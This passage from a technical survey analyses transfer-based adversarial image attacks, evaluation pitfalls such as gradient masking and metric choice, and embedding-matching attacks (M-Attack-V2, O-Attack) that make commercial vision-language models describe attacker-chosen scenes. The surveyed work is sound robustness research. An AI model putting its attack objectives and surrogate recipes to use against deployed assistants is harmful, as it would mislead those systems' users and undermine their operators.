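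Real pairs of models differ much more than this calculation assumes. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, attacked four models that match images with captions. ALBEF and TCL process images and text together in some of their layers, while the two CLIP models encode them separately, one with a vision transformer (ViT) and the other with a convolutional network (CNN). The attacks changed each image by up to 8/255 and also replaced one word of the caption. They succeeded if the model no longer ranked a correct caption first. These are the results for SGA, an earlier attack that Yu and colleagues used for comparison:

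| Surrogate | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP ViT | CLIP CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 99.9% | 87.4% | 37.1% | 39.9% |
| TCL | 92.7% | 100% | 37.0% | 41.4% |
| CLIP ViT | 22.8% | 25.3% | 100% | 53.7% |
| CLIP CNN | 15.4% | 18.4% | 38.8% | 99.9% |

With ALBEF as the surrogate, the average over the other three models is 55%, but none of the three is within 15 points of that figure.

The table also shows that alignment cannot fully explain transfer. The cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, but attacks made on TCL fooled CLIP CNN 41.4% of the time, while those made on CLIP CNN fooled TCL only 18.4% of the time. Demontis and colleagues' other two factors could account for the difference, since CLIP CNN may have larger input gradients or a less regular loss.

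Yu and colleagues tried to remove the part of the surrogate's gradient that is specific to the surrogate. They estimated this part by optimising a second perturbation on an almost featureless image, the average of the whole dataset plus a little noise. They reasoned that this perturbation must depend mainly on the model because the image has so little content. At each step, they subtracted from the attack gradient most of its component along the gradient associated with this perturbation.

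With TCL as the surrogate, this raised the average success rate on the other three models to 77.0%, from 71.4% for SA-AET, an earlier attack. The gain came entirely from the two CLIP models, where success rose by 10 to 12 points. Success against ALBEF, the target most like the surrogate, fell from 98.7% to 93.4%. Some of what Yu and colleagues removed as specific to TCL was probably common to TCL and ALBEF, so an attacker targeting only ALBEF would have done better to keep it.

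## Measuring success and comparing the two kinds of attack

No transfer attack can reach a lower loss on the target than the best white-box attack with the same budget, but this limit doesn't fully apply to success rates. Suppose a ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.30 on one altered image and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. On another altered image, it gives the true class 0.40 and a single wrong class 0.45. The first image has the lower untargeted ℓ, but only the second is misclassified. A white-box attacker who minimised ℓ exactly could therefore fail where a transfer attack succeeded. To avoid this, the attacker can minimise the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, which is negative only when the model is wrong.

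Evaluators often report robust accuracy, the share of images that the target classifies correctly under every change within the budget. As Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) explain in *RobustBlack*, computing it exactly is generally intractable, so evaluators use attacks to find an upper bound. If an attack makes the model misclassify an image, that image is not robust, but an image that withstands the attack may still be misclassified under another change within the budget. Evaluators can combine several attacks by counting an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. Adding transfer attacks can lower this bound but never raise it.

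### Gradient masking

If a transfer attack fools the target more often than a white-box attack does, the white-box attacker used a poor optimiser or an unsuitable loss. A common cause of this result is gradient masking, where a defence makes the model's gradients useless for the attack but doesn't eliminate the adversarial images that fool the model.

Multiplying all of a model's logits by 100 makes it appear robust to PGD. A gap of 2 between the top two logits becomes a gap of 200, and the probabilities of the wrong classes fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the log-probability is then exactly zero, so PGD never moves from its starting point. Transferred images still fool the model as often as before, because the largest logit is still the largest and the predictions stay the same.

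Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made the problem widely known in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine recently published defences, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. One warning sign of masked gradients they listed was that black-box attacks beat white-box ones. In their 2019 guidelines for evaluating defences, Carlini and colleagues recommended trying a transfer attack as a check, even when the evaluator has the target's weights.

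AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, made many of these checks routine. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth is Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Fixed settings make results comparable between papers. But AutoAttack isn't designed around any particular defence, so testing a new kind of defence may still require an attack designed for it.

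It is also not always the best choice for transfer. Fenaux and colleagues ran it on ordinary ImageNet surrogates, and the resulting images raised the error rate of ordinary targets by 27.0 percentage points. Images from Admix, a transfer method that mixes other pictures into the input, raised the rate by 46.9 points.

Some white-box attacks perform badly even without gradient masking. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with ε = 4/255. P2FA, a method designed for transfer, fooled it on 2.0% of images with full access to the model. Another transfer method, OPS, fooled it on 2.2% using only an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Plain PGD with full access reached 32.2%, so P2FA's low success rate was due to the attack rather than the model.

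A success rate that falls as the budget grows is another sign of a poor search. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' targeted white-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, the FAP method succeeded on 94.0% of images at a budget of 4/255 but only 73.0% at 16/255. The larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does, so an exact search would succeed at least as often. The attacks took ten steps, each a quarter of the budget, which may have been too coarse at 16/255.

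### What a failed transfer attack shows

A transfer attack usually tests one altered image per original. If the target classifies that image correctly, the evaluator has learned about only one point in a set of allowed images with 2^150,528 corners. White-box attacks also check only a few points, but they use the target's own loss to find them.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests on purifiers show how misleading a failure can be. A purifier, such as DiffPure, cleans up the image before a classifier sees it. The researchers placed several purifiers in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and made untargeted attacks with ε = 4/255. The results for DiffPure were:

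| How the attacker computed the gradient | Error rate with DiffPure |
|---|---|
| No attack | 4.8% |
| Through the classifier alone | 6.0% |
| Through a mean filter and the classifier | 7.4% |
| Through a Gaussian filter and the classifier | 7.8% |
| Treating the purifier as if it left the image unchanged | 15.8% |
| Through a simpler diffusion purifier and the classifier | 63.6% |

An evaluator who stopped after the first four attacks would have concluded that DiffPure worked well. The fifth used DDIM, a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, which made it practical to compute gradients through the whole process. Averaged over the eight purifiers tested, this attack caused errors on 79% of images. (The study's headline figure of 80.4% also includes the classifier with no purifier.)

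The attacker had the weights of the classifier behind the purifier, so these are not pure transfer results. They are closer to the public image encoder case, where the attacker already has part of the target. They are still strong evidence against relying on a purifier to protect a public classifier.

### Which images count as successes

Papers count successes in different ways. Suppose that a model classifies 70 of 100 unaltered images correctly. An attack makes it wrong on 15 of those 70, and changes its answer from one wrong class to another on 10 of the other 30:

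| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all images misclassified after the attack | 45% |
| Share of predictions that changed | 25% |
| Share of initially correct images that became wrong | 21% |
| Accuracy lost | 15 points |

The first measure counts the model's ordinary mistakes as attack successes, which makes less accurate models look more vulnerable. Adversarial training often lowers ordinary accuracy, so the problem is worst for defended targets. Fenaux and colleagues' defended ImageNet models misclassified 28.3% of unaltered images, and the best attack using ordinary surrogates raised this to 32.0%. Reporting a 32% success rate would credit the attack with nearly nine times as many errors as it caused.

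Counting only images that the target first classified correctly avoids this. Studies that compare several models often keep only images that all of them classify correctly, so that every model is tested on the same images. This is fair, but it probably lowers the measured success rates, because the remaining images are easier to classify and tend to lie further from the decision boundaries. Success rates from studies that select images differently are not directly comparable, even for the same model and ε.

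### A permissive protocol and three stricter ones

Most transfer papers report untargeted attacks with ε = 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that this overstates how far models really share weaknesses, because such a large change can damage the content of the image and lower any model's accuracy. They ran seven attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested the images on an ordinary ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, using 500 images that all the models had classified correctly. The table shows average success on the three targets for five of the attacks:

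| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

The best attack's success rate fell from 72% to 14% when the budget was a quarter as large. Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend the second column as the main test and the third as a further check. They consider the last column too strict to separate good attacks from bad ones, since almost all of them score zero.

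The choice of surrogate mattered just as much. At 16/255, PGD images made on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the same three targets 78% of the time on average, compared with 6% for those made on the ordinary ResNet-50. An evaluator could easily mistake an improvement this large for the benefit of a new attack method.

These results are only weak evidence that general damage to the image explains the high rates at 16/255. PGD had the same budget as the other attacks and barely transferred from the ResNet-50, so a large ε alone was evidently not enough to fool the targets. A better test would add random noise of the same size, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013, or use perturbations made for a different image. If these changes also fooled the targets half the time, the explanation would be convincing.

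Targeted success is much less likely to happen by accident than untargeted success, because with 1,000 classes a damaged image is unlikely to be classified as the chosen one. But an attacker who needs only some error may still succeed when the targeted rate is low, so the right measure depends on the attacker's goal.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divide the transfer rate by the white-box rate on the same target, because some targets are harder to fool than others. The ratio is useful only if the white-box attack is strong. For transfer from an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the ratio was 0.21 with PGD (6.8% divided by 32.2%) and 0.66 with OPS (8.8% divided by 13.4%). OPS transferred slightly better, but its ratio was three times as high mostly because its white-box rate was much lower.

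Their broader claim is that defences trained for robustness come to share weaknesses, so breaking one leaves the others vulnerable. The evidence supports this well for purifiers, but shows only a tendency among the four adversarially trained classifiers, where PGD images made on one fooled the others just 5.8% of the time on average at 4/255.

### Settings chosen by looking at the target

Many transfer attacks work best on the target if stopped partway through, before they overfit to the surrogate. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) shows this for a momentum attack and, to compare methods fairly, evaluates each one at its best step. For each image, this is the step at which the attack most often fooled the target on all the other images.

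Choosing the stopping point for each image from the target's results on the other images avoids the most obvious form of cheating, which is to use the result on the image itself. Every method also gets the same help, so the comparison between them may well be fair. But using those results amounts to querying the target, so the success rate is no longer that of a pure transfer attack. An evaluation should choose the stopping point on models that are neither surrogates nor targets.

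### Equal iterations or equal running time

Untargeted attacks can require very different amounts of work per iteration, although many papers treat the usual ten iterations as a fair basis for comparing them. With Djilani and colleagues' settings, ten iterations require 10 model calls per image for MI-FGSM, 60 for VMI (which also uses gradients from nearby points) and 150 for Admix.

Their results show how much this can matter. They made images on an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 with ε = 16/255 and tested them on an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50:

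| Attack | Iterations | Model calls | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 10 | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 50 | 50 | 93.8% | 12.7% |
| VMI | 10 | 60 | 94.8% | 12.7% |

VMI beats MI-FGSM by 6 points on the ordinary target when both run the same number of iterations. When both make roughly the same number of model calls, VMI leads by 1 point on that target and the two are level on the adversarially trained one. Most of VMI's apparent advantage in this test therefore came from extra computation.

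Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks by running time, since an attacker has no reason to care about the number of iterations. They first ran selected targeted attacks against a DenseNet-201 for 100 iterations instead of the usual 40, and most improved. They then gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of images.

Comparing attacks by running time instead of number of iterations changed the ranking. After 100 iterations, momentum with random resizing (MIDI-FGSM) did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, a "spatial momentum" method. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast per iteration, so it did better when both ran for the same time. With enough iterations, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, in less time than Admix took to run 40 iterations.

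Running time depends on the hardware and code quality, so published times are hard to reproduce. The number of gradient computations is a reasonable alternative when the surrogates are the same. Both measures are better than the number of iterations.

Suya and colleagues also found no reliable way for an attacker to know when to stop. In one targeted test, the attack fooled the surrogate on every image almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and kept rising. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, success peaked after about ten iterations, although the attack kept improving on the surrogate until the end. They recommend running attacks until success on the target levels off. This is sensible for comparing methods, but an evaluator who then reports the peak success rate has again used the target to choose a setting.

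They also advise testing in harder settings, where attacks differ more. Against an adversarially trained target, the best and worst attacks differed by up to 30 points.

### Which advances survived re-evaluation

More than a hundred transfer attacks now exist, and the papers introducing them usually report an improvement over earlier methods. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, re-ran many of them in a single framework. For untargeted attacks, they used 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 surrogate, ε = 16/255 and ten iterations.

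Their published averages include the surrogate itself, which nearly every attack fools almost 100% of the time. The averages below leave it out. The last column covers the seven ordinary targets and five defended ones:

| Attack | Three convolutional targets | Four transformers | All 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45% | 16% | 29% |
| I-FGSM | 29% | 12% | 22% |
| MI-FGSM | 50% | 23% | 33% |
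| I-FGS²M | 37% | 16% | 26% |
| PC-I-FGSM | 50% | 23% | 33% |
| VMI | 65% | 47% | 49% |
| RAP | 79% | 43% | 50% |
| GRA | 83% | 63% | 65% |

MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, beat the plain iterative attack by 11 points. Of four later methods that change how the attack uses gradients, I-FGS²M (which gives pixels with larger gradients larger steps), AI-FGTM and VA-I-FGSM did worse than MI-FGSM, and PC-I-FGSM did about as well. Wang, Ge and colleagues suggest that some earlier papers had not compared methods fairly.

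VMI, RAP and GRA still clearly outperformed MI-FGSM. However, the benchmark fixes the number of iterations rather than the amount of computation, and VMI, for example, computes several gradients per iteration. The table therefore doesn't show how much of each improvement comes from a better idea and how much from extra computation.

The ranking of attacks also depends on the target models. RAP, which seeks images that still work after a further small change, beat VMI by 14 points on the convolutional networks but lost by 4 on the transformers. The surrogate was also convolutional, so testing only on convolutional networks would have favoured RAP. An evaluation meant to cover unknown targets should include at least one model family not represented among the surrogates and report its results separately.

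The results for the adversarially trained target are almost useless for ranking the weaker attacks. I-FGSM scored 39.7% and MI-FGSM 40.6%, but the formula counts every misclassified image as a success, and the target would probably have misclassified most of those images without an attack.

Zhao and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about earlier methods by comparing attacks of the same type under matched settings. The latest version of their study, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), covers 23 attacks and 11 defences, including Google Cloud Vision. They found that DI (random resizing and padding) outperformed all later attacks of the same type. They also found that DiffPure was vulnerable to transfer attacks, which agrees with Wang, Zheng and colleagues' result.

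GRA nearly doubled MI-FGSM's average, so neither study shows that progress has stopped. But a new method's claimed gain over an old one is weak evidence until someone has tested both with the same surrogate, targets and amount of computation.

### Black-box attacks on leading defences

Djilani and colleagues tested whether black-box attacks that do well on ordinary models also work against the best defended ones. They attacked nine defended ImageNet models from RobustBench, following its protocol with 5,000 images, untargeted attacks and ε = 4/255. The main test used query attacks, single-surrogate transfer attacks and hybrids of the two.

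Basic adversarial training stopped most of the attacks. LGV, one of the best transfer methods, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90% of images, but no transfer attack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on more than 3%. AutoAttack, which had access to the model's weights, fooled the adversarially trained model on 44%, so there were adversarial images that the transfer attacks failed to find.

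In a further test, they compared an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with an adversarially trained one as the surrogate. The table gives the highest success rate among nine transfer attacks for three of the targets:

| Target | AutoAttack (white-box) | Transfer, ordinary surrogate | Transfer, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basic adversarial training | 50.5% | 2.2% | 14.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L, heavier training and data augmentation | 26.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
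| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L, a robust and an ordinary model combined | 25.5% | 2.8% | 7.6% |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that a model's robustness to AutoAttack indicates its robustness to black-box attacks fairly well. This is roughly true across the whole set of models, but not for small differences in AutoAttack robustness. Among three models with the same basic adversarial training, AutoAttack's success rate fell from 50.5% on the smallest to 42.9% on the largest. All ten transfer attacks did slightly better on the largest, possibly because it had the same architecture as the surrogate.

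The combined model in the last row is another exception. It was the hardest of the nine for AutoAttack to fool, but transfer attacks with ordinary surrogates fooled it more easily than they fooled the other top models, probably because one of its two parts is an ordinary model. With a robust surrogate, it was harder to fool than the ConvNeXt-L.

They also suggest that adversarial training can be a highly effective baseline defence for systems accessible only through an API. This conclusion calls for some caution because replacing one surrogate raised the success rate on the ConvNeXt-L eightfold, and they did not test transfer attacks that combine many robust surrogates. The low success rates apply only to the attacks they tried, and the AutoAttack figures show how much higher the rates could go with better attacks.

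### One model under both kinds of attack

The most robust model in their study, according to RobustBench's ranking, was an adversarially trained Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues attacked it in several ways at ε = 4/255:

| Attack | What the attacker had | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | the target's weights | 25.98% |
| Best of nine transfer attacks | an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 | 1.22% |
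| Best of nine transfer attacks | an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2 | 8.95% |
| Square Attack | up to 1,000 queries per image, no surrogates | 8.65% |
| Cai and colleagues' surrogate search | queries and a set of surrogates that included robust models | 12.55% |

The model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.56%, so its robust accuracy at this ε is at most that. The attack's success rate is only 25.98% because the other 40.44% of images include those the model misclassified without any attack. A better white-box attack might fool the model on some of the remaining images, so its robust accuracy could be lower than 59.56%. For the same reason, transfer attacks could succeed more than 25.98% of the time. Their strict limit is the success rate of a perfect white-box attack, which nobody knows.

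AutoAttack did much better than the other attacks, so the comparison shows no sign of gradient masking. If Square Attack or a transfer attack had done better, the evaluator would have had to distrust the 59.56% figure and look for a better white-box attack.

The 1.22% supports only the claim that none of nine particular attacks on one ordinary surrogate fooled this model on more than about one image in 80. We can infer almost nothing from it about the model's robustness. It also slightly overstates the success an attacker could expect, because the attacker would not have known in advance which of the nine attacks would work best.

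With a robust surrogate of the same architecture, the best transfer success rate rose from 1.22% to 8.95%. The target was the same, so the lower rate mostly reflected a poor choice of surrogate. Without sending any queries, the transfer attack reached about a third of AutoAttack's success rate and slightly exceeded that of Square Attack, which used up to 1,000 queries. The 8.95% rate is the better estimate of the risk from an attacker who knows or guesses that the model is defended, but a larger or more closely related set of surrogates could raise it further.

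The 12.55% comes from a hybrid attack and should be labelled as such in any table of transfer results. The attack's surrogates also included an adversarially trained Swin-B, a smaller model from the same research group as the target, with the same type of architecture and defence. An attacker would have such a similar model only if someone had published one.

The 17-point gap between AutoAttack and the best transfer attack roughly measures how much the defender gains by keeping the weights secret, given these attacks and surrogates. That gain would disappear if the weights leaked. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights would need both figures, but one who wants to know whether the model is robust should rely on the white-box result.

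## Applying the objective to closed vision-language models

GPT, Claude and Gemini are vision-language models, so they reply in free text. Their developers publish neither the weights nor a list of classes. A transfer attacker therefore has no label, common to the surrogates and the target model, whose probability they could raise on the surrogates. Most recent attacks use a target picture instead of a target class.

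### From class labels to embeddings

Suppose the attacker has a photograph of a butterfly and wants the model to describe a person in bed with several cats. They pick a photograph of that scene as the reference image x_ref. (Most papers call it the target image.) The list of numbers that an image encoder returns is the picture's embedding, and similar pictures have similar embeddings. Writing E_i for the encoder of surrogate i, the attacker solves

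$$\min_x \; -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \cos\big(E_i(x),\, E_i(x_{\text{ref}})\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|x - x_{\text{nat}}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The objective still averages the attacker's loss ℓ over the surrogates under the same L-infinity budget. The only change is that ℓ is now the negative cosine similarity of two embeddings, which reaches its minimum of −1 when they point in the same direction. Similarity is computed only between embeddings from the same encoder, so the surrogates don't need a common list of classes or embeddings of the same length.

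The sign of the objective needs care here too. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, maximise the cosine similarity, which is equivalent to the version above. (A different Zhao led the 2022 study of evaluation practice.) Liu and colleagues (2024) print the objective as minimising a similarity, which would push the image away from the reference, but they describe it as minimising a distance, so they evidently mean the version above.

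The new loss has a lower limit, unlike the untargeted log-probability. If a surrogate's cosine similarity is c, the gradient with respect to its embedding has length √(1 − c²) divided by the embedding's length. The numerator is 0.98 at c = 0.2 and 0.60 at c = 0.8. Surrogates that already match the reference therefore contribute smaller gradients, although backpropagation through the encoder may change this.

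### What the attacker now has to assume

The attack depends on closed models representing images much as public encoders do. If they do, a butterfly picture that the public encoders place near the bedroom scene will probably be near it in the closed model's representation too. The language model, working normally, can then describe a bedroom.

Outsiders can't directly compare a closed model's internal features with those of a CLIP encoder, because they can't see the closed model's features. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared two open models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5, with two CLIP encoders, measuring whether they arranged 1,000 captioned photographs in similar patterns. The similarity extended over several late layers and was sometimes higher between earlier layers than between the final ones. This is weak evidence about closed models, especially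 since LLaVA's encoder is itself a CLIP model.

The main evidence is therefore the attacks' success, which could have more than one explanation. For example, a closed model might contain a public encoder or a closely related one, and the attacker would then have part of the target, as with the shared encoders discussed earlier.

### From Bard to GPT-4o

In 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues ran an early test on a commercial model, attacking Google's Bard in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* They used three surrogates and 100 images and had modest success. Their method combined the Common Weakness Attack with frequency changes. When Zhao and colleagues ran it against much newer models, it succeeded on 11% of images with GPT-6 Astra, 12% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

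Liu and colleagues used 12 CLIP encoders. They counted an attack as successful if a GPT model judged that the target's description mentioned the chosen object. These are their results for three of the six commercial models:

| Chosen object | GPT-4o, 8/255 | GPT-4o, 16/255 | Claude 3.5, 8/255 | Claude 3.5, 16/255 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8/255 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% | 56% | 91% | 40% | 92% |
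| Bird | 56% | 97% | 38% | 80% | 38% | 83% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% | 41% | 79% | 35% | 82% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% | 37% | 74% | 29% | 82% |
| Car | 22% | 52% | 18% | 42% | 16% | 50% |

The attack made GPT-4o mention a cat 99% of the time, but a car only about half as often. Cars were the hardest of the five objects on all nine models tested, including the three open ones, and at both budgets. Liu and colleagues suggest that some labels are less representative than others. That might explain a gap between cats and deer, but it fits cars poorly because they are common in photographs. The choice of reference pictures may matter as much as the object they show. An evaluation that tests only one easy object could overstate the general success rate by a factor of two.

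The scoring was also lenient because it ignored whether the altered image still looked acceptable. Under a second measure, which counted an attack as a failure if the altered image was badly distorted, the success rate at 8/255 exceeded 30% for most objects.

An attacker doesn't strictly need the embedding objective to make the model mention something that is also an ImageNet class. Liu and colleagues attacked three open vision-language models using their 64 classifiers. The success rate again rose with log T, but the slope varied greatly between models, and small sets of surrogates had little success.

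### M-Attack-V2

M-Attack, an earlier method, compares random crops of the altered image with random crops of the reference. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from successive steps were almost perpendicular, even though crops of the altered image often overlapped heavily. Vision transformers divide an image into a fixed grid of patches, so a small shift changes the contents of every patch and can completely change the gradient.

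M-Attack-V2, in the version revised in October 2026, averages the loss over several crops at each step and replaces the heavily cropped reference with a small group of similar pictures. Averaging over crops reduces gradient noise much as adding surrogates does, and the benefit likewise levels off if the crops' gradients are correlated. This averaging can't remove a bias that all the surrogates share.

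Zhao and colleagues used four CLIP surrogates and ε = 16/255, and paired each original photograph with a reference image. A language model scored how closely the target's description matched the reference, and a score of 0.3 out of 1 was enough for success:

| Target | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 52% |
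| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 97% |

The larger test is more reliable where it is available, because a success rate near 60% on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The results varied even more than that. In other tables with nominally the same settings, M-Attack-V2's success rate ranged from 58% to 76% on GPT-6 Luna and reached 69% on GPT-6 Astra. M-Attack-V2 still outperformed M-Attack in the larger test, where M-Attack succeeded 26% to 32% of the time on the three GPT-6 models.

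The perturbation budget strongly affected success rates on the harder targets. In a separate comparison, the success rate on GPT-6 Astra was 13% at 4/255, 44% at 8/255 and 68% at 16/255. On Grok 4.7, it was already 98% at 8/255.

In a small study, participants looked for altered pictures among 50 images. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, they found 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged only 2% of the originals. At 8/255 they found 27%. The participants knew that some images had been altered, so ordinary users would probably notice fewer, but "imperceptible" is still too strong a word for changes of 16/255.

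Newer models were not consistently harder to fool. The GPT-6 models look more robust than GPT-5, on which the attack succeeded for 96% to 100% of images. But the success rate on Claude models rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Sonnet 5.5. The older tests used GPT-4o to score the answers and the newer ones used GPT-6.1 Sol, so either trend could partly come from the change in scoring model.

The GPT-6 models may represent images less like CLIP than the other targets do. Adding two surrogates that were not CLIP models raised success on the three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points, to between 73% and 83%. That fits this explanation, although success on the other targets was already so high that there was little room for a similar gain.

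### O-Attack

Nie and colleagues published O-Attack in September 2026. It compares embeddings from several late layers of each encoder instead of only the last, and it uses captions as well as pictures. It also rewards agreement between the surrogates. If s_i is the similarity score on surrogate i and s̄ is the mean score, the objective is roughly

$$\min_x \; -\bar{s}(x) + \lambda \operatorname{Var}_i\big(s_i(x)\big)$$

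Here λ sets how heavily the attack penalises disagreement among the surrogates. The full objective has one term like this for images and another for captions, and it takes the variance over random crops as well as surrogates.

Nie and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound that also makes the attacker's assumption precise. Suppose the target's score is a weighted average of the surrogates' scores, apart from some error. Scale the weights so that their mean is one, and let κ be their variance. If σ is the standard deviation of the surrogates' scores, then

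$$s_{\text{target}} \;\ge\; \bar{s} - \sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma - \text{error}$$

Suppose an image scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 on three surrogates, giving a mean of 0.6 and a σ of 0.22. If the target behaves exactly like one of the three, κ is 2 and the bound is 0.29, just below the 0.3 that the image would score if the target matched the third surrogate. An image that scored 0.6 on all three would score 0.6 on any such target. The penalty is a milder version of minimising the worst surrogate loss. The bound is not useful if the error is large, and nobody outside the company can measure that error for a closed model.

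The main test used 1,000 images, ε = 16/255 and three CLIP surrogates. An attack counted as a success if its score exceeded 0.5. O-Attack's success rate averaged 77.1% across ten commercial models, compared with 65.5% for M-Attack-V2 in the same test. O-Attack's rate ranged from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3, with 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Nie and colleagues describe four of the ten "commercial" models (Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5) as open-weight, though they accessed them through an online service. The average over the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models alone is 81.4%, so including the open-weight models doesn't inflate the headline figure. But the Gemini model was a Flash-Lite version, which is smaller than Google's best model.

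O-Attack also did well with fewer surrogates. Across six of the models, it averaged 81.4% with three surrogates, and 74.9%, 70.3% and 60.0% with three smaller sets of one or two surrogates. Adding a fourth CLIP model raised the average only to 82.2%. The gains seem to level off early, as Qian and Kang found with shopping agents.

These averages are probably somewhat higher than a real transfer attacker could expect. Nie and colleagues compared four versions of one setting on the same six commercial models, and the version used for the main results did best, at 81.4% against 73% to 76% for the others. An attacker who sent no queries could not have known which version to pick. Zhao and colleagues likewise chose their surrogates after comparing candidate sets on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. They then tested on newer models, which is fairer, but they picked the step size partly from results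 on two of those models.

### When a language model keeps the score

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs the chosen class, but free-text answers need a judge, and these studies use another language model. Nie and colleagues prompt the target model to describe both the altered image and the reference image, and the judge then rates how similar the two descriptions are. Using the target's own description of the reference is sensible because models describe the same image differently.

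The measured success rate depends heavily on the evaluator's threshold. On Nie and colleagues' scale, a score of 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject from a different perspective or with details missing, and 0.3 to 0.5 means only the same general theme. If Zhao and colleagues' judge used a similar scale, their threshold of 0.3 would count as successes some descriptions that share only a theme with the reference. When Nie and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, O-Attack's success rate fell steadily and approached zero on many models.

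An attack can also score highly when the model has noticed something odd. Nie and colleagues tell the judge in their prompt not to penalise extra information that doesn't contradict the other description. In one of their examples, the original image showed a toy fire engine and the reference showed geese on water. One model described a surreal composite of a duck and a toy-like structure. Someone relying on that answer would probably realise that something was wrong with the picture, but the judge could still give the answer a fairly high score.

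Keywords are a useful check. People wrote a few keywords for each reference image in Zhao and colleagues' 100-pair test, and the judge measured how many of them the target's description matched:

| Measure of success for M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score, threshold 0.3 | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| At least a quarter of the keywords | 69% | 70% | 99% |
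| At least half of the keywords | 50% | 48% | 88% |
| All of the keywords | 20% | 16% | 48% |

The same answers from GPT-6 Astra can therefore give a success rate of 20% or 69%, depending on how they are scored. Even AttackVLM, an older attack that almost never succeeded by similarity score, met the loosest keyword measure on 13% to 17% of images by matching a quarter of the keywords. Evaluators should score unaltered images the same way, to show how often a description matches by chance.

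GPT-6.1 Sol was both the judge and one of the targets. A model might judge its own phrasing more leniently than another model's, but the almost identical results for Astra and Sol show no sign of a large bias. GPT-6 Astra wrote most of the keywords for the 1,000-pair test. On the 100 references that also had human keywords, both sets gave the same decision 87% to 93% of the time. This supports the keyword measure, but comparing the similarity scores with human ratings would be more valuable.

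### Why the success rates do not form a ranking

It would be easy to line up 99%, 77% and 60% and conclude that attacks are getting worse or models safer. But the studies differ in almost everything except the budget:

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | mention one of five objects | match a reference image | match a reference image |
| Surrogates | 12 | 4 | 3 |
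| Success | object mentioned | similarity of 0.3 | similarity above 0.5 |
| OpenAI targets | GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo | mainly GPT-6 models | GPT-5.4 |
| Source of references | chosen object classes | competition photographs | everyday scenes from MSCOCO |

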